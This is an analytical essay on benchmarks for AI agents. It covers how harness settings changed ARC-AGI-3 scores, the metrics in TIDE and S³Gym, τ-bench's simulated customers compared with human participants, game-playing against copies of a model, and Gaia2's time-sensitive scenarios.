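On the same day in September, ARC Prize published a second result for GPT-6 Astra, 99.9%, on the same private games but with a different harness. The Standard harness, which gave 62.7%, passes on only the visible notes the model keeps. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and shortens long histories by summarising them, which is called compaction.

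The dispute had begun in July, when OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two causes. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record holds at most 42 grids, while people need about 50 actions for a single late level of one public game. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about one sixth as much output as before.

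François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, largely accepted this. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. This makes companies harder to compare, since each has its own settings. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result.

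How much Astra's score depends on its memory becomes clearer when the amount of reasoning varies:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra needs very little reasoning at each turn when its earlier reasoning is preserved. When it isn't, more reasoning effort helps a lot, presumably because the model has to reconstruct what it had already worked out. However, Astra does better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little, which doesn't fit this pattern. With reasoning off, it may work through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

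The title of TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with similar settings, even on the easier public games, so most of Astra's further gain must come from the model. TNW is right to criticize the comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which many outlets made, including TNW itself, because those scores come from different harnesses. With the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

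Both September figures measure how well Astra learns by exploration. It scored 62.7% when it had to decide what to write down for itself, and 99.9% with the kind of memory its provider designed for it. The second condition is closer to how people use Astra at work.

An earlier experiment is harder to interpret. The foundation had researchers build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other games. Without a harness, Opus 4.6 scored 0% on both a variant of a game called TR87 and a game called BP35. With a harness from Duke University, which lets the model run code to search its own history, it scored 97.1% on the TR87 variant and 0% on BP35. Neither game is among the three the researchers worked on. If they had seen neither, the harness carried over to one new game and failed on another. The Decoder, however, presents the result as success on a known game and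 failure on an unfamiliar one, and the foundation also concludes that such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. Opus 4.6 nearly matched human efficiency on TR87, which shows that it could read the grids and use the controls.

Strands Agents has since claimed that Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95% with its own open-source harness, compared with the model's official 30.16%. This figure probably isn't comparable with Astra's result on private games, because outsiders normally have access only to the public ones.

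### Comparing the score with people

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline for each level includes only people who finished it, who were probably better than most. Alberto writes that humans reliably score above 90%, but OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, though the rules for choosing games also make a score well below 100% likely. If OpenAI's estimate is right, an agent that scores 48% is about as good as the average tester, and one that scores 100% is much better.

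Efficiency in actions also differs from efficiency in money. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while the foundation paid people about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. Counting actions makes sense where trying things is risky or slow, as in a laboratory, but matters less where an agent can reset a program and try again for free.

The count penalises agents that search without understanding, but efficient search can still earn some points without the kind of reasoning that the designers wanted to measure. A small neural network that learned which actions would change the picture won a competition in the summer of 2025, before the full release. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. General-purpose language models did not reach that level under the official setup until Opus 5, although the games and scoring rules were different.

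ARC Prize notes that the ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed mechanics and definite goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. An agent that joins a company also has to discover unwritten rules, but it can read documents and ask colleagues, and some of its mistakes can't be undone. A good score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model can work out hidden rules by acting, but not whether it can do so equally well in an office.

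### Training on similar games

A company can train a model on thousands of invented games in the same format without seeing any of the private games. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, which used static puzzles. In one test, Gemini 3 used the usual code for the puzzles' colours in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned that code.

The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Results on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles made by Guanghan Ning, are some evidence that the model's ability is narrower than its 30.2% score suggests. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as Kimi K3 and Fable 5, and gained much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus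 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, but Witness can't show what data Anthropic used.

Even after such training, the score would be informative, because a model that has played many puzzle games still has to find out which rules apply in a new one. The human testers also got used to the format by playing about nine games in a session. But the score would show only that the model explores well in this kind of game, and we would need tests in other formats to conclude that it explores well in general. The same doubt applies to GPT-6 Astra, which appeared later still.

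### Repetition and memory within one attempt

ARC-AGI-3 scores show how many actions an agent used compared with people, but not how it wasted actions. *TIDE* (2026) proposes three measures computed from trajectories and applies them to 17 models in five environments, including Sudoku, the ice puzzle FrozenLake, simulated household chores in AlfWorld and online shopping in WebShop.

The first is the area under the curve of tasks solved over time:

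$$\text{AUV} = \frac{1}{N}\left(P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_{N-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}P_N\right)$$

$P_t$ is the share of tasks solved within $t$ turns, and $N$ is the number of turns considered. If two agents each solve 80% of the tasks within a four-turn limit, but one solves them all on the first turn and the other on the fourth, their AUVs are 0.7 and 0.1. In AlfWorld, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both solved 80.7% of the tasks, but Gemini had the higher AUV (62.9% against 59.0%) because it usually finished sooner.

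*TIDE* describes AUV as a measure of improvement during an attempt, but the curve can rise even when the agent isn't improving. An agent that guesses blindly, with a 10% chance of success on each turn, will solve about 65% of its tasks within ten turns. A fixed routine that finishes quickly also has a high AUV. AUV measures how soon agents succeed, so we need other evidence to show that they learned.

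The loop ratio comes closer to measuring a failure to learn. It is the share of an agent's actions that immediately repeat a cycle, which is either a series of actions that returns the environment to an earlier state or a single action that changes nothing. An agent that walks into the same wall three times in a row, out of ten actions in total, has a loop ratio of 20%, since the first attempt doesn't count.

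Weak models often loop: Mistral-7B spent 63.3% of its FrozenLake actions in loops, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct 32.0%. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were at or near zero in every environment. The paper concludes that most of the models have remarkably high loop ratios, but only 18 of its 85 values are above 10%. A low ratio proves little, because an agent can make a new mistake every time. Repetition is a fault only if the environment responds the same way each time. It is sensible to try the same move again on ice where the agent sometimes slips.

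The third measure, the memory index, is the AUV when the agent sees the full record of the attempt minus the AUV when it sees only the task and the current observation. The index was positive in WebShop, where earlier pages contain information that the current one lacks. It was negative for several models in FrozenLake, where the agent can see the whole board, so the record of earlier turns seems to have distracted them. When the researchers varied how many past turns an agent could see, most of the benefit came from the last five.

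Preserving memory raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points, a very different result from the one in TIDE. The results probably differ because an agent in ARC-AGI-3 has to remember rules it discovered many turns ago, which the TIDE environments rarely require. Testing agents only on tasks like those in TIDE would suggest that long memory is of little use to them.

### Improvement across attempts

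An agent may also learn from one attempt to the next. *S³Gym* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with seven text-based games, including Minesweeper, Snake, Tetris and Trust Evolution, a game in which the agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with an opponent.

Each game has an easier version for practice and a stricter one for the test. In Snake, for example, hitting a wall has no effect during practice but ends the game in the test. The agent plays 30 practice games and takes a three-game test before practice begins and after every three practice games. During practice it never sees the official rewards, so it has to estimate the value of each move itself, and these estimates stay in the record it learns from. In one condition the agent keeps the raw record of past games, and in another it writes a summary of what to repeat and what to avoid.

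Neither form of memory was clearly better. Across the 49 pairings of seven models and seven games, summaries led to more improvement in 25, raw records in 21, and three were tied. The differences within individual pairings were large. For example, GPT-5.5 improved much more at a chess task with summaries, but much more at Plants vs. Zombies with the raw record. According to the paper, summaries work when a game comes down to a few rules, and raw records work when details of particular situations matter. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The paper gives Minesweeper as an example of a game that favours raw records, and four of the seven models did improve more with them, but five had higher average test scores with summaries.

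The main difficulty is that three games per test are too few to separate learning from chance. *S³Gym* measures improvement by the area between the score curve and the agent's first test score, counting only the parts where the curve is above that score, so chance alone can produce an apparent improvement. In Nullify, an arithmetic puzzle, each test game apparently scores 0 or 1. An agent that never learns and has a constant 50% chance of solving each puzzle would have an average improvement of about 4.2. Of the 14 values reported for Nullify, 12 are lower than this, and the highest is 7.4. A better design would test the same agent equally often without its memory and compare the two curves. *PAST-Bench*, as *S³Gym* describes it, does this kind of comparison with matched sequences of tasks, switching retained experience on and off.

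The researchers also tried training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on its own practice games. In Trust Evolution, its score rose from 0 to as high as 30 and stayed above the starting level in 18 of 19 later tests. In Plants vs. Zombies, its score fell from 23 to 6 after the first round of training and never recovered. Its score in three other games stayed at zero. The gain and the loss are both too consistent to be chance, so training a model on its own experience can help or harm it.

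The researchers compared the agents' estimates of their rewards with the official rewards on 116,117 moves. Agreement on whether a move earned anything ranged from 50% in the chess task to 88% in Plants vs. Zombies, but its correlation with improvement at the next test was −0.01. The researchers conclude that judging moves accurately isn't enough for agents to improve. That may well be true, but random variation in a three-game test would hide all but a strong relationship.

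## Tests that involve users and other agents

A customer is harder to work out than an ARC-AGI-3 game, whose rules are hidden but stay the same throughout. Part of what the customer wants is also hidden, but she may change her mind, and her replies depend on what the agent says. Agent benchmarks rarely test such interactions, and those that do need a person or a program to play the other person.

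### Why a recorded conversation cannot test interaction

The simplest test would replay a real conversation. The agent reads the customer's first message and replies, then receives the customer's second message from the record, and so on. This stops working as soon as the agent says something the original employee didn't. Suppose a customer complains that a parcel hasn't arrived, the employee asks for the order number, and the customer answers "4471". If the tested agent instead asks whether a neighbour took the parcel in, which may be a better question, "4471" makes no sense as a reply.

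It is impractical for test designers to write a user's answer to everything the agent might say. If the agent has five plausible replies at each of eight turns, there are $5^8 = 390{,}625$ possible conversations, and a ninth turn raises the number to almost two million. Most designers therefore use a simulated user, a second language model that plays the customer and writes its replies during the test.

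### How τ-bench works

The best-known test of this kind is τ-bench, which the customer-service company Sierra released in June 2024. It has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline.

Each task starts with an instruction that only the simulated customer sees. In an example quoted on Steel.dev's *tau bench* page, the customer is Aarav Sanchez, who is patient and shy and wants to return a portable charger. Before confirming, he is to decide to return a bookshelf and a cycling helmet as well, and he would like the refund as website credit. The agent instead has the shop's policy on what it may do for customers, and tools for reading and changing the order database.

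The two models then talk. The agent has to find out who the customer is, look up the order, check the request against the policy and notice when the request grows from one item to three. Its tool calls change the database during the conversation. At the end, a program compares the database with the single correct final state and searches the agent's messages for any facts that the task required it to pass on. The agent succeeds only if both checks pass (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026, *Lost in Simulation*). Adapting clearly helps here, because a plan written before the conversation couldn't include Aarav's order number or the two extra items.

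The original tasks are less reliable than the design. The airline tasks reward agents that do nothing, and Princeton's *Benchmark* page also reports known faults in 24 of the 50, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies.

### What the later versions changed

In the original τ-bench, the customer can only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the customer tools as well. Its new tasks involve a telephone company. The customer has a simulated phone and can, for example, read its status bar or switch off airplane mode. The agent can change only the company's records, so it has to talk the customer through any steps on the phone.

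The designers built these tasks by combining small faults, each with a function that creates it, the steps that repair it and a check that it is gone. This produced 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. The check tests whether the phone works, so any sequence of steps that repairs it passes.

This design also allows a comparison between an agent that has to guide the customer and one that holds all the tools, including the customer's, with no customer involved. Success was around 20 percentage points lower when the agent had to guide the customer, although the faults were the same. Errors by the simulated customer may explain some of that drop. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated customer had an error rate of 16% in the telephone tasks, with 6% critical errors. In the shop tasks, where no phone limits what the customer can do or report, the rates were 40% and 12%.

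The third version, τ³-Bench, appeared in March 2026. It corrects many of the old tasks and adds banking tasks, in which the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents. It also adds phone calls with accents, background noise and callers who interrupt. The launch scores for the banking tasks and calls come from Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement. The later scores come from LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* page, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* and Sierra's *τ-voice*.

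| Tasks | Best score reported at launch | Latest best score found |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone company, in writing (June 2025) | 49% | 99.3% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Bank, in writing (March 2026) | about 25% | 51.3% (Qwen3.8 Max) |
| Spoken calls under realistic conditions (March 2026) | 38% | 67% (a Grok voice model, April 2026) |

The telephone tasks no longer distinguish between the leading models. The bank tasks still do, but their difficulty has little to do with customers. At launch, the best model succeeded on about 25% of the bank tasks, and on only 40% when the experimenters gave it exactly the documents it needed. Most of its failures therefore remained even when it didn't have to search. Sierra attributes these failures to difficulty drawing the right conclusions from the documents and carrying out the right actions, so a low score on the bank tasks is weak evidence that a model deals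 badly with people.

The spoken calls use the same tasks and checks as the written ones, on which the best models reach about 85%. The 18-point gap comes from both the difficulty of live speech and the difference between voice models and text models.

### Requests that change during a conversation

Aarav's change of mind had to be written by hand. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) produces such changes automatically from ordinary static questions. It extends a 2025 study by Laban and others, which split complete instructions into pieces, revealed them over several turns and found that models lost track. Users in the earlier study only added information, while users in the new one also take back things they said.

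The method works backwards from a problem with a known answer. GPT-5.1 identifies the user's goal and the important details, then writes earlier turns that lead to this request through three kinds of change. Suppose the final request is to book a table at a vegan restaurant in Brooklyn. The user might start by looking for a restaurant in New York and mention only later that she is vegan (a reveal). She might then replace New York with Brooklyn (a revision) and, once the search is complete, ask for a booking instead (a switch). The last turn always completes the original problem, so the original checking program can score the final answer.

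In the main experiment each kind of change occurs twice, which gives up to seven turns. These are the results for five of the nine models, with the score on the original problem first and the score after six changes second:

| Model | Arithmetic (GSM8K) | Database queries (BIRD-SQL) | Search (BrowseComp+) | Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
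| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |

DeepSeek V3.2's loss of zero points in the software tasks needs careful interpretation because it was allowed more tool calls than most models. The usual limit was 100 calls per turn, and Tack and colleagues report that several agents, including GPT-5.1, reached it, mostly by searching through files. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 were allowed 200 because they reached the limit more readily. The software column therefore partly measures the effect of the call limit. It is also based on 50 tasks, so GPT-5.5's six-point loss is a net loss of three tasks.

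The arithmetic result is more reliable, with 200 problems and losses of 16 to 22 points for all nine models. But the losses are surprisingly similar. GPT-5.5 lost slightly more than GPT-5.1, although it scores higher on every original problem set. All current models may share a weakness, or some of the invented histories may no longer lead clearly to the original answer, which would lower every model's score by about the same amount. Scores also fell steadily as the number of changes rose, but that would be expected under either explanation.

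The user's lines follow a script, so the test covers less of a conversation than its length suggests. An optional setting rewords the lines to fit the agent's last reply but keeps their content the same. In the arithmetic version, an agent could answer "noted" six times and solve the problem at the end, so the value of adapting is zero by this report's definition. The test measures whether a model can keep track of which details still hold, and models that score 99% on the original questions do this unreliably. It can't measure whether an agent asks good questions, because the scripted user doesn't answer them.

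### Service records in place of a simulated user

*CirrusBench* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,500 tasks that need no tools and 425 that do, built from real support tickets at a cloud-computing service. Where the employee who handled the ticket used a tool, the benchmark returns the result the tool gave at the time.

Real customers send things that a simulated user rarely would. In 771 of the 1,500 tasks, the customer attached an image, usually a screenshot. The researchers converted these images to text, including irrelevant details such as the clock, battery level and navigation bar, so the agent has to pick out the error message. In other ways the records are tidier than real support conversations, because the researchers removed greetings, merged messages sent in quick succession and kept only tickets that ended in a solution.

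CirrusBench uses records of real customer conversations, so its customers can't respond to the agent. Yu and colleagues therefore treat each conversation as a sequence of single-turn subtasks, each with its own check. This can show whether an agent recognises when to ask a question. Of the 3,307 replies they classified, 483 request information and 130 clarify something, and they report that agents tend to close cases too early without asking what they needed to know. But if an agent asks something the employee in the record never asked, it can't receive a genuine answer. The simulated customers in τ-bench can answer such questions, though they may not behave like real customers.

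### The same tasks with people and with simulated users

Two studies in 2026 tested how much this matters by replacing τ-bench's simulated customer with recruited people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people play the customers across all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task, and compared the results with those of 31 simulated users. Seshadri and colleagues used only 18 of the shop tasks but recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups.

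| | Zhou and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tested agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Success with people | 63.6% | 45.2% (US participants) |
| Success with simulated users | up to 77.8% | 50% |

The 77.8% is the highest of 31 values, so it overstates the typical gap, but the agent did succeed more often with most of the general-purpose models as users than with people. The 50% follows from how Seshadri and colleagues chose their tasks. They ran each task five times with a simulated user, then picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five.

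Averages can hide errors that cancel out. Both studies therefore also sort the tasks by difficulty and compute

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} w_b \left| s_b^{\text{people}} - s_b^{\text{simulated}} \right|$$

where $s_b$ is the agent's success rate in difficulty group $b$ and $w_b$ is that group's share of the data. ECE stands for expected calibration error. With US participants, Seshadri and colleagues found an error of 15.1 points. Tasks that the agent never completed with the simulated user succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, while tasks with a simulated success rate of 60% succeeded only 39.0% of the time.

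The first of these differences may be partly a selection effect. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time will still fail it five times in a row about a third of the time. If tasks are chosen because the agent failed them five times, it will therefore do better when it tries them again, even with the same simulated user. The drop from 60% to 39% is harder to explain this way, though it concerns only three tasks.

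For comparison, Zhou and colleagues applied the same formula to separate batches of people and found that one batch differed from another by 8.1 points. The best simulated user on this measure, played by GPT-4o, differed from people by 9.6 points, and the one played by GPT-5.1 differed by 17.2. Some simulated users therefore predict success almost as well as a second group of people would, even though none of them talks much like a person.

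People are also an imperfect standard, because the participants were playing customers and could fail a task by forgetting or misreading an instruction, such as one to mention the cycling helmet. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the user alone in 62.2% of those with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users. Real customers have no such instructions to misread, so the 45.2% figure probably understates how well the same agent would serve people who know what they want.

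In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants' judgments of success also differed from the results of the database check. They judged that 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check had succeeded, and that 33% of those that passed had failed or succeeded only in part. The score is therefore a poor measure of customer satisfaction. The check may still be correct, since a customer can't see the database and may leave happy after the agent has broken the company's rules.

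### How simulated users differ from people

Simulated users differ from people most visibly in being more cooperative. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns when playing a customer, compared with 15.3% for people. When something goes wrong, people complain, while simulated users more often suggest another approach.

Simulated users also express themselves more completely than people do. Zhou and colleagues found that 29.0% of people's turns were short, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. A person might write only that she needs help with a return, while a simulated customer often opens with a full name, an email address and an order number, so the agent doesn't have to ask for them.

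Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated users create an "easy mode" for agents. This is plausible, but they didn't vary cooperation and clarity separately, so their data can't show how much each contributes. In a small trial of 50 tasks, they prompted GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people they had observed. Some of its habits became more like people's, but overall similarity fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

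Scores also depend on which model plays the user. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks and changed only the customer:

| Model playing the customer | Agent's success |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

Two laboratories could report 67% and 76% for the same agent without either making a mistake. The bias doesn't always favour the agent. Success rates were lower with four models trained specially to imitate users or human behaviour than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the role instructions.

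A single simulated customer also hides differences between groups of people. The agent completed 50.6% of the tasks when the US participants spoke Standard American English and 39.4% when they spoke African American Vernacular English. Among those over 55, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. The differences between countries were small and not statistically significant.

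### Whether simulated users rank agents correctly

Testing with simulated users takes less of people's time and is easier to standardize than testing with human participants. Seshadri and colleagues expected participants to need 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. At that pace, people would spend about 26 hours testing one agent once on τ-bench's 165 tasks, and another 26 hours on each new version. Researchers can also give a simulated user the same instructions and settings for every agent. Its words still vary, and the success rates in the last table had standard deviations of 1.2 to 3.5 points over three runs.

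The better defence of simulated users is that developers mostly want to know which of two agents is better, and the order is still right if the simulated user makes the task easier by the same amount for both. But some agents may benefit more from an easy user than others. Suppose agent A asks whenever something is missing and succeeds in 80% of tasks, whether or not the first request was complete. Agent B guesses instead, and succeeds in 90% of tasks when the request was complete and 40% when it wasn't.

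| Who plays the customer | Complete first requests | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated user | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| People | 50% | 80% | 65% |

These numbers are invented, but the studies did observe the habit they depend on. The agent that guesses does better with the simulated user.

Neither human study can show whether such reversals happen in practice, because each tested only one agent. The nearest evidence comes from *GAUGE* (2026), which replaced τ²-Bench's cooperative shop customer with simulated customers who differed in cooperation, patience and assertiveness. The average score of 12 variants of an agent fell from 0.47 to 0.27, but their order stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.83. This is only limited evidence against reversals, because all the customers were simulated and some of the variants were deliberately damaged. The damaged variants scored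 zero and would rank below a working agent with almost any customer.

Whether simulated users sound human is a separate question. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators saw pairs of programming sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and were asked to pick the real one. They picked the simulated one in 46% of 312 judgements, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. So a simulated user can pass for a real one, at least in programming. But agent B would keep its advantage even if nobody could tell simulated customers from real ones by their style, as long as the simulated ones left out less information. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) cites surveys that have long distinguished between whether a simulator behaves like people and whether it serves its purpose.

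Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons of agents, then repeating a smaller selection of tasks with people and reporting whether the ranking holds. Until someone does this for several agents at once, a lead of a few points on τ-bench is evidence only of better performance with customers like the simulated one.

### Games and negotiations with other agents

A customer usually wants the agent to succeed. An opponent in a game or a negotiation may not, and the score then depends on who the opponent is. The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much. In each round two players choose whether to cooperate. Both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 5. One possible strategy, tit for tat, cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Another never cooperates. Over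 ten rounds they score as follows:

| Strategy | Points against tit for tat | Points against a player who never cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 30 | 9 |
| Never cooperate | 14 | 10 |

The strategies rank differently in each column. Against a mix of opponents, tit for tat has the higher average when more than one in 17 of them plays tit for tat, so the designer's choice of opponents determines which strategy wins.

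The scoring rule matters as much. If the benchmark counts matches won instead of points, tit for tat can never win, because it never ends a match with more points than its opponent. It loses 9 to 14 to the player who never cooperates. Counting wins in this game therefore rewards exploitation, even when cooperation earns far more points.

*Skill Issue* (Cheng, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) has each model play against a copy of itself, which avoids having to choose an opponent. The two copies receive the same game in different languages, so only the language can give one of them an advantage. Three small models of about four billion parameters played six games, including tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in eight languages, for a total of 518,400 matches. The score is wins minus losses, divided by the number of matches, so it runs from −1 to 1.

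On average, all three models played best in English, and Hebrew was consistently among their weakest languages. In tic-tac-toe, Google's Gemma averaged −0.22 when it read and reasoned in German. Its average rose to +0.20 when it still read the game in German but reasoned in English, so it evidently had the skill but couldn't use it fully when reasoning in German.

Static tests predicted some of these results. Across the eight languages, the models' playing strength correlated with their scores on a multilingual version of MMLU at 0.73 to 0.92. But Gemma, which had the lowest MMLU average, varied least between languages when it played, and Qwen, which had the highest, was among those that varied most.

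Even these scores depend on which languages are included, since each language's average comes from matches against the other seven. Playing against a copy also leaves out much of what makes opponents difficult. A copy has the same habits and blind spots, so a model can do well against it without having to work out how a different kind of player thinks.

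## Tests in which the environment changes on its own

*System1-Arena* (2026) notes that most benchmarks for web agents, customer support and coding pause the environment while the model decides. The model can take as long as it likes without missing anything. A simulated customer, for example, stays silent until the agent replies. When a model plays against a copy of itself, the two sides take turns, and the games in ARC-AGI-3 change only when the agent acts.

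*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) calls such environments synchronous. A real-time environment also changes while the agent is reasoning, so each action takes effect in whatever situation exists when the agent produces it.

Suppose that at 9:00 an agent puts an 11:00 meeting in its user's calendar and books a taxi for 10:30. At 9:10 a colleague emails to move the meeting to 10:30, so the taxi would come too late. A test can score whether the agent notices the email, whether it also reschedules the taxi, and how soon it does so.

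The colleague's email is an asynchronous event, meaning it arrives regardless of what the agent is doing. The taxi creates a deadline, because moving the booking is useless once no taxi could get the user there on time. Rules can also change during the task. If, partway through the morning, the taxi company starts requiring an hour's notice, a booking that would have worked at 9:00 fails at 9:45, and the agent has to stop relying on what it learned earlier.

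A plan written at 9:00 can't include the new time, so the agent clearly benefits from adapting. It would benefit just as much if the simulation stopped the clock whenever the agent was thinking. When the clock keeps running, the agent also loses time by thinking.

### Scheduled events in Gaia2

The main test of this kind is Meta's *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), which has 1,120 scenarios on a simulated phone with twelve apps, such as email, calendar, messaging and taxis. Human annotators wrote 800 of them, and the other 320 are altered versions of 160 of those. The scenarios run on Agents Research Environments, a simulation platform that *ARE* (2025) introduced.

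The platform represents everything that happens as a time-stamped event. Designers can schedule an event at a fixed time or relative to another event, such as ten minutes after the agent reports its plan. They can also make an event depend on a condition. For example, a taxi can be cancelled only if the agent has booked one.

By default, the agent is notified of new emails, messages and calendar changes made by other people, but not of new products in the shop. The harness inserts pending notifications before each call to the model. An agent with nothing to do can call a tool that waits for a set time or for the next notification. While the agent waits, the simulation jumps from event to event, so a scenario that covers hours can run in minutes.

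The simulated clock keeps running while the model generates text. If a colleague's email arrives just after the model starts a 20-second step, the model doesn't read it until the step ends.

### How Gaia2 checks actions

For each scenario, an annotator recorded the shortest sequence of write actions that solves it. A write action changes something, for instance by sending an email or moving a booking. The agent can read any amount without penalty.

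The verifier first checks that the agent used each write tool exactly as often as the annotator did. It then looks for an action by the agent that matches each of the annotator's. Details such as identifiers must be identical, while a language model judges free text such as the wording of an email. Actions that depend on one another must come in the right order. Where timing matters, an action that the annotator placed $\Delta t$ seconds after the event it depends on must fall within

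$$[\Delta t - 5,\ \Delta t + 25] \text{ seconds.}$$

When an action should immediately follow an event, annotators assign it a delay of two seconds, so the agent has 27 seconds after the event to complete it. Suppose the agent needs three steps to read the colleague's email, find the taxi booking and change it. An agent that takes 5 seconds per step finishes in 15 seconds and passes, but one that takes 12 seconds per step needs 36 seconds and fails, even if all its decisions are right.

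The verifier matched human labels on 98% of 450 attempts. A language model given all the criteria in one prompt matched them on only 72%, and nearly half of the attempts it accepted were failures. The verifier is strict, though. It fails an agent that enters a wrong time and then corrects it, because the agent took an extra write action. It also fails an agent that sends the right message through the wrong one of two messaging apps. This strictness is reasonable for actions that can't be undone, but it means that some failed attempts end with a correct calendar.

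### Results for separate abilities

Gaia2 reports seven abilities separately. Execution requires many changes in the right order, and Search requires finding and combining facts. In Ambiguity, the agent must notice that a request is unclear or impossible. Adaptability tests how the agent responds to the consequences of its own actions, such as a reply to its email, and Time tests whether it acts at the right moment. Noise adds random tool failures and irrelevant events. In Agent2Agent, other agents control the apps, and the tested agent must message them.

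These are average scores over three runs, in percent:

| Model | Execution | Search | Ambiguity | Adaptability | Time | Noise | Agent2Agent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 69.2 | 79.6 | 51.9 | 40.4 | 0.0 | 35.4 | 17.9 | 42.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | 62.1 | 60.6 | 27.3 | 42.1 | 8.5 | 31.2 | 32.5 | 37.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 59.8 | 24.2 | 38.1 | 8.1 | 27.7 | 27.9 | 34.8 |
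| GPT-5 (low effort) | 52.7 | 64.2 | 39.6 | 30.2 | 2.3 | 28.3 | 24.6 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 57.7 | 18.1 | 17.5 | 7.3 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 25.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 34.2 | 36.0 | 8.3 | 24.0 | 0.8 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.1 |
| GPT-5 (minimal effort) | 31.9 | 26.2 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 5.2 | 13.1 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| Grok-4 | 8.8 | 57.5 | 9.4 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 15.6 | 14.4 | 15.7 |

All these models date from 2025. In June 2026, the newest entry on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* was DeepSeek-V3.1 Terminus, dated 30 September 2025, with an overall score of 23.1%. The Harbor experiments used newer models, but they don't show how well those models handle a changing environment, because in at least some of the converted tasks the events meant to change it never happened.

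Across the leaderboard's 16 entries, the Execution ranking is almost the same as the Adaptability ranking (rank correlation 0.97), but its correlation with the Time ranking is only 0.38. For these models, a test of ordinary multi-step work would have predicted which adapt best on Gaia2, but not which act on time.

The design of the Adaptability scenarios probably explains much of the first result. The change occurs only after the agent completes the first part of the work and reports to the user. In the main experiments, a scenario ended as soon as the agent failed any part, so an agent that made an ordinary mistake early never encountered the change.

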